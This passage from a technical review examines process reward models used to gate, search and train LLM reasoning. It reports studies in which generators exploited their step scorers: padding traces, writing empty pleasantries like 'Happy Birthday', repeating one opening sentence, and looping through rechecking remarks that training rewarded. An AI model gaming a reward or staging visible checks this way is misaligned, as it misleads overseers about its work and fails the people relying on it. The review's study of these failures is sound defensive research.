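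The system can detect such changes by ignoring the gate on a random sample of perhaps 2% of steps, rewriting some drafts the gate would have accepted and keeping some it would have rejected. Where the final answers can be checked, the results from these steps keep the table of gains up to date.

| What changes | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More rejections, same success rate at each score | Harder problems | Keep the threshold and expect higher costs |
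| Lower success rate at the same score | The scorer overrates the new text | Recalibrate or retrain the scorer |
| Same scores, different gain from rewriting | One of the two models has changed | Measure the gains again and reset the threshold |

For agents whose actions have lasting effects, the random sample should leave out rejected actions that could do damage. The builder can test those in a copy of the environment instead.

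## Training the generator on step scores

Step scores can also serve as a reward for training the generator. The generator writes traces, a PRM scores the steps, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring steps more likely. Search and gating leave the generator unchanged, so a scoring mistake affects one problem at a time. With training, the generator learns over hundreds of rounds to produce the kinds of steps the PRM overrates.

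Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. The generator writes a group of traces for one problem, often eight. Trace i, with reward $r_i$, then gets the training signal

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of traces with a positive signal more likely and the rest less likely. Usually the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

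That reward is hard to game but carries little information. If all eight traces fail, every signal is zero, and a generator that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all eight attempts 85% of the time. All the steps in a trace also get the same signal, whether or not they are correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a judge check each step of 1,000 solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct. Step scores could in principle fix both problems.

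### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every extra step adds to the sum. For example, if a generator has a 40% chance of solving a problem and the scorer correctly returns that chance after each step, a step that leaves the chance unchanged still adds 0.4 to the sum.

| Trace | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Change in value |
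|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step solution | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 2.35 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| The same, with the answer repeated three times | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 5.20 | 0.60 | +0.55 |
| One useful step, four restatements, a fatal error | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.10 | 3.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded failure above the short solution, even though every score is accurate. Using the minimum score or the change in value instead does not reward repetition.

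Each of these alternatives has a weakness. Rewarding the change in value makes the total reward depend on how good the trace looks at the end. Rewarding the minimum step score favours stopping early, because the minimum can only fall or stay level as a trace gets longer. If a correctness scorer gives a harmless opening remark 0.99, a trace that stops there scores higher than almost any real solution.

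Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train generators on about 8,000 competition problems. To approximate the minimum, they replaced each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become roughly 0, 0 and 0.2. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its low score as credit, and later steps receive almost none.

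With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, training on the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The last column below leaves out AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Training reward | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
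| None | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| Right answers | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores, plus right answers on 10% of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

(The paper gives the second row's average as 49.3%, but its five results average 48.3%.)

Training on step scores alone matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two rewards gave a five-point lead, which came almost entirely from AMC23, where the combination solved 33 problems instead of 24. With two other base models, the combination led the next best reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so adding some checked answers probably helps, but by less than five points.

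### What generators learned to write

Using the minimum step score delayed the point at which the generator exploited the scorer but did not prevent it. In the run that trained without checking answers, the reward kept rising around step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every such run. The generator had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right has to score each step without information about whether anything follows, and it can give an irrelevant pleasantry a high score because the pleasantry contains no mistake.

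Other reward designs led to other shortcuts. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the generator wrote plans and never attempted the solution, because plans scored better than attempts that might contain errors. When the reward was an average that penalised traces with more steps, the generator put everything into one very long step, which left the step scorer with no other steps to compare.

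Training can collapse even when the reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct. In one run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the generator started writing long, repetitive traces that still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then stopped rewarding the answers in such traces, but the generator learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

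In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used families of PRM, Skywork and Qwen, first on edited text and then as training rewards. For the first test, they had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes breaking the logic. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
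|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, which is the correct behaviour. But Skywork mostly failed to penalise added assumptions, and both scorers often accepted a solution to a different question. The paper describes Skywork as the better of the two at catching swapped questions, but these averages don't support that. The averages may make the scorers look worse than they are, because ProcessBench contains many flawed solutions and a score already near zero can't fall much further. In a separate test, text optimised to raise a scorer's output greatly increased a small Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions, but mostly failed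 to do so for the two larger PRMs.

The training test used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and problems from AIME 2024, with PRM scores as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary describes the two runs together as having rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.

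The generator trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but incorrect mathematics. The one trained on Qwen's wrote the same single sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the Qwen PRM. This is the weakness of the minimum again, because a trace that asserts nothing has no bad step to lower its reward.

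The researchers had the trained generator's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, to measure how much of the gain in Skywork reward came from style. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained generator. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from anything that rewording leaves unchanged, such as the layout of the argument, and may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

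The same kind of edit changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, although that test used the larger version of the PRM. A scorer can be insensitive to style on ordinary text and still have a bias that the generator learns to exploit during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar gap for models that check final answers, which were more accurate than fixed rules on a static test but easier to exploit in training. Checkers that output a number were also more robust than those that write out their reasoning, which casts some doubt on Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that generative PRMs might stop the empty replies. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should judge a PRM by what a generator learns from it.

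The AIME training problems were also very hard for such a small generator. It almost never wrote a correct solution, so the PRM had little good reasoning to reward. Cheng and colleagues' generators started from much higher accuracy and improved a good deal before they began to exploit the scorer.

### Keeping the scorer up to date

With every update, the generator's text moves further from the data a fixed scorer was trained on. PRIME, a 2025 training method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, updates the scorer along with the generator. Its scorer uses implicit rewards, which need only final-answer labels, as *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains the scorer on the right and wrong answers in each new batch, then trains the generator on a combination of step rewards and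 answer rewards.

In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME-trained model averaged 48.9%, up from 39.5% for its base model. Two models trained from the same base on answers alone averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. Because the training recipes differed, the comparison can't show whether the step rewards helped, but it makes a large effect on accuracy unlikely. PRIME also needs a checkable answer for every problem, and its scorer gets no direct signal when a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step.

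Another approach is to train the scorer on harder errors before anyone relies on it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two 8-billion-parameter models against each other. An attacker rewrites a correct step, and the PRM judges whether the result is still correct. The attacker receives a reward of +1 for an error that the PRM accepts, 0 for an error that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two models take turns training, and half of the PRM's examples are the attacker's current and earlier attempts, so that it keeps detecting earlier kinds of error.

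Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM, and 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the new PRM tied with the best earlier one for one solver and did slightly worse for the other three.

These gains come from using the PRM to guide a solver at test time. The researchers didn't train a generator on the PRM's scores, so how well it resists exploitation is still unknown. The attacker also gets no reward for empty text, because empty text isn't an error. A PRM trained this way might therefore catch more elaborate mistakes but still approve empty text such as "Happy Birthday".

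### Letting checked answers take precedence

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary answer rewards when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM's step scores only when every trace in the group is wrong. Such groups were common. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and after one pass of ordinary training it still failed every attempt on 39.9%.

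When VeriGate switches to the PRM, it credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the trace. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
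| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restriction. It greatly improved the product, which performed terribly without it, and left only a one-point difference between the two ways of using the scores.

The paper reports average relative improvements of about 20% for this generator and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but the gains in percentage points are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two thirds of the smaller generator's gain comes from a single benchmark. An improved version of answer-only training reached 26.6%.

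Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the training signal doesn't change if all the summed scores for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. This doesn't protect against a PRM that overrates every *step* by the same amount, because longer traces accumulate more of the excess. For example, if a group contains a two-step trace and a four-step trace, and all six steps get the same positive score, the opening step gets a signal of +1.7 in the longer trace and −0.2 in the shorter one. The generator therefore still has an incentive to pad its traces, but only on problems where every attempt has failed.

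The opposite restriction can make sense in other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to compare two responses and write a critique. It rewards a good critique only when the model also picks the better response, and it keeps updating the critique scorer as the model changes. In its data, a wrong choice nearly always came with a flawed critique, so ignoring those critiques lost little. In Xie and colleagues' mathematics sample, about half of the steps in failed solutions were correct, so the same rule would discard a lot of useful feedback.

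Xie and colleagues keep both signals active and normalise them separately, so that noise in the step scores can't distort the comparison of answers. A judge model scores each step against a checklist for the problem. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter generator and 2.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with training on one checklist score for the whole response. On AIME 2025, the share of traces with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

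### Steps that rules can check, and attempts that failed

Some fields have explicit rules for intermediate steps, so they don't need a learned scorer. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses such rules for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether flaws in a medical study could have distorted its results. Published guidelines set out the criteria and the order of decisions, so a program can check each step. Training on these checks gave an F1 up to 20% higher than that of leading models and 6.5% higher than training on final judgements alone.

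Step rewards can fail to train a generator even when they come from exact checks. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on long chains of equations and logical rules. Half of the problems had no valid answer, which the models were supposed to recognise. The researchers tried splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit markers, and took step rewards from a judge model, the generator's own uncertainty, and rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones. They also tried several ways of combining these rewards with answer rewards. None of these methods gave the models a useful learning signal, at any size or on either task. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and doesn't list a trained PRM among them.

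Perhaps the models rarely got far enough into a chain for step rewards to differ between attempts. With answer rewards alone, all three learned to reply "Unknown" to every equation problem, which is right half the time. Adding one correct worked solution to every group helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model more than finer grading of its failed attempts did, raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%.

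The best-known negative verdict on PRMs comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, an early open reasoning model, which lists them among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and they are hard to label accurately at scale. A learned reward model is also prone to exploitation, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. Later work has weakened the third objection by combining step scores with checked answers, but Cheng and colleagues' runs without such answers support it.

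### Filtering a generator with the scorer that trained it

A builder may want to train a generator on a PRM and then use the same PRM for best-of-N selection or gating. Selection and gating depend on wrong steps scoring lower than right ones, but training on the PRM teaches the generator to write wrong steps that score well. Training can make the mistakes this PRM misses far more common, whereas even a wide search without training mostly selects from mistakes the generator already makes.

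Suppose half of a generator's steps are right, and a gate accepts 80% of the right steps and 10% of the wrong ones. About 89% of the accepted steps are right. If training the generator on the gate's scorer raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 60%, and half of the steps are still wrong, only 61% of the accepted steps are right. The gate also rejects fewer steps than before, which an operator could easily mistake for progress. In an extreme case, Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run, a gate would have accepted every trace at any threshold, though none of the traces solved the problem.

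Agrawal and colleagues scored one generator trained directly on the Qwen PRM and another trained with VeriGate. Their results show how a second scorer can expose the problem.

| Generator | Qwen PRM score | Math-Shepherd PRM score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the product of Qwen scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Trained with VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The Qwen PRM scores the first generator much higher than VeriGate, although the two are equally accurate. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which neither generator was trained against, scores VeriGate higher, but it is much worse at finding errors on benchmarks. The researchers interpret this higher score as a sign of better reasoning. Since accuracy is the same, it is safer to conclude only that the first generator's high scores don't carry over to another scorer.

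A builder should keep at least one scorer out of the generator's training, preferably one with a different base model and different labels, and recalibrate it on the trained generator's output. Two PRMs trained on the same dataset may make the same mistakes, so checked answers are still the better test where they exist.

People who read the traces face a similar problem. Xie and colleagues found that when a checklist rewarded visible effort, such as re-verification, 48.1% of the resulting generator's traces on AIME 2025 looped through rewriting and rechecking, often without finishing. Scoring the steps separately reduced this to 26.5%. A remark such as "let me verify this" is ordinarily some evidence that the model is checking its work, but much weaker evidence once training has rewarded the remark itself. An overseer then has to look at whether the check could have caught an error.
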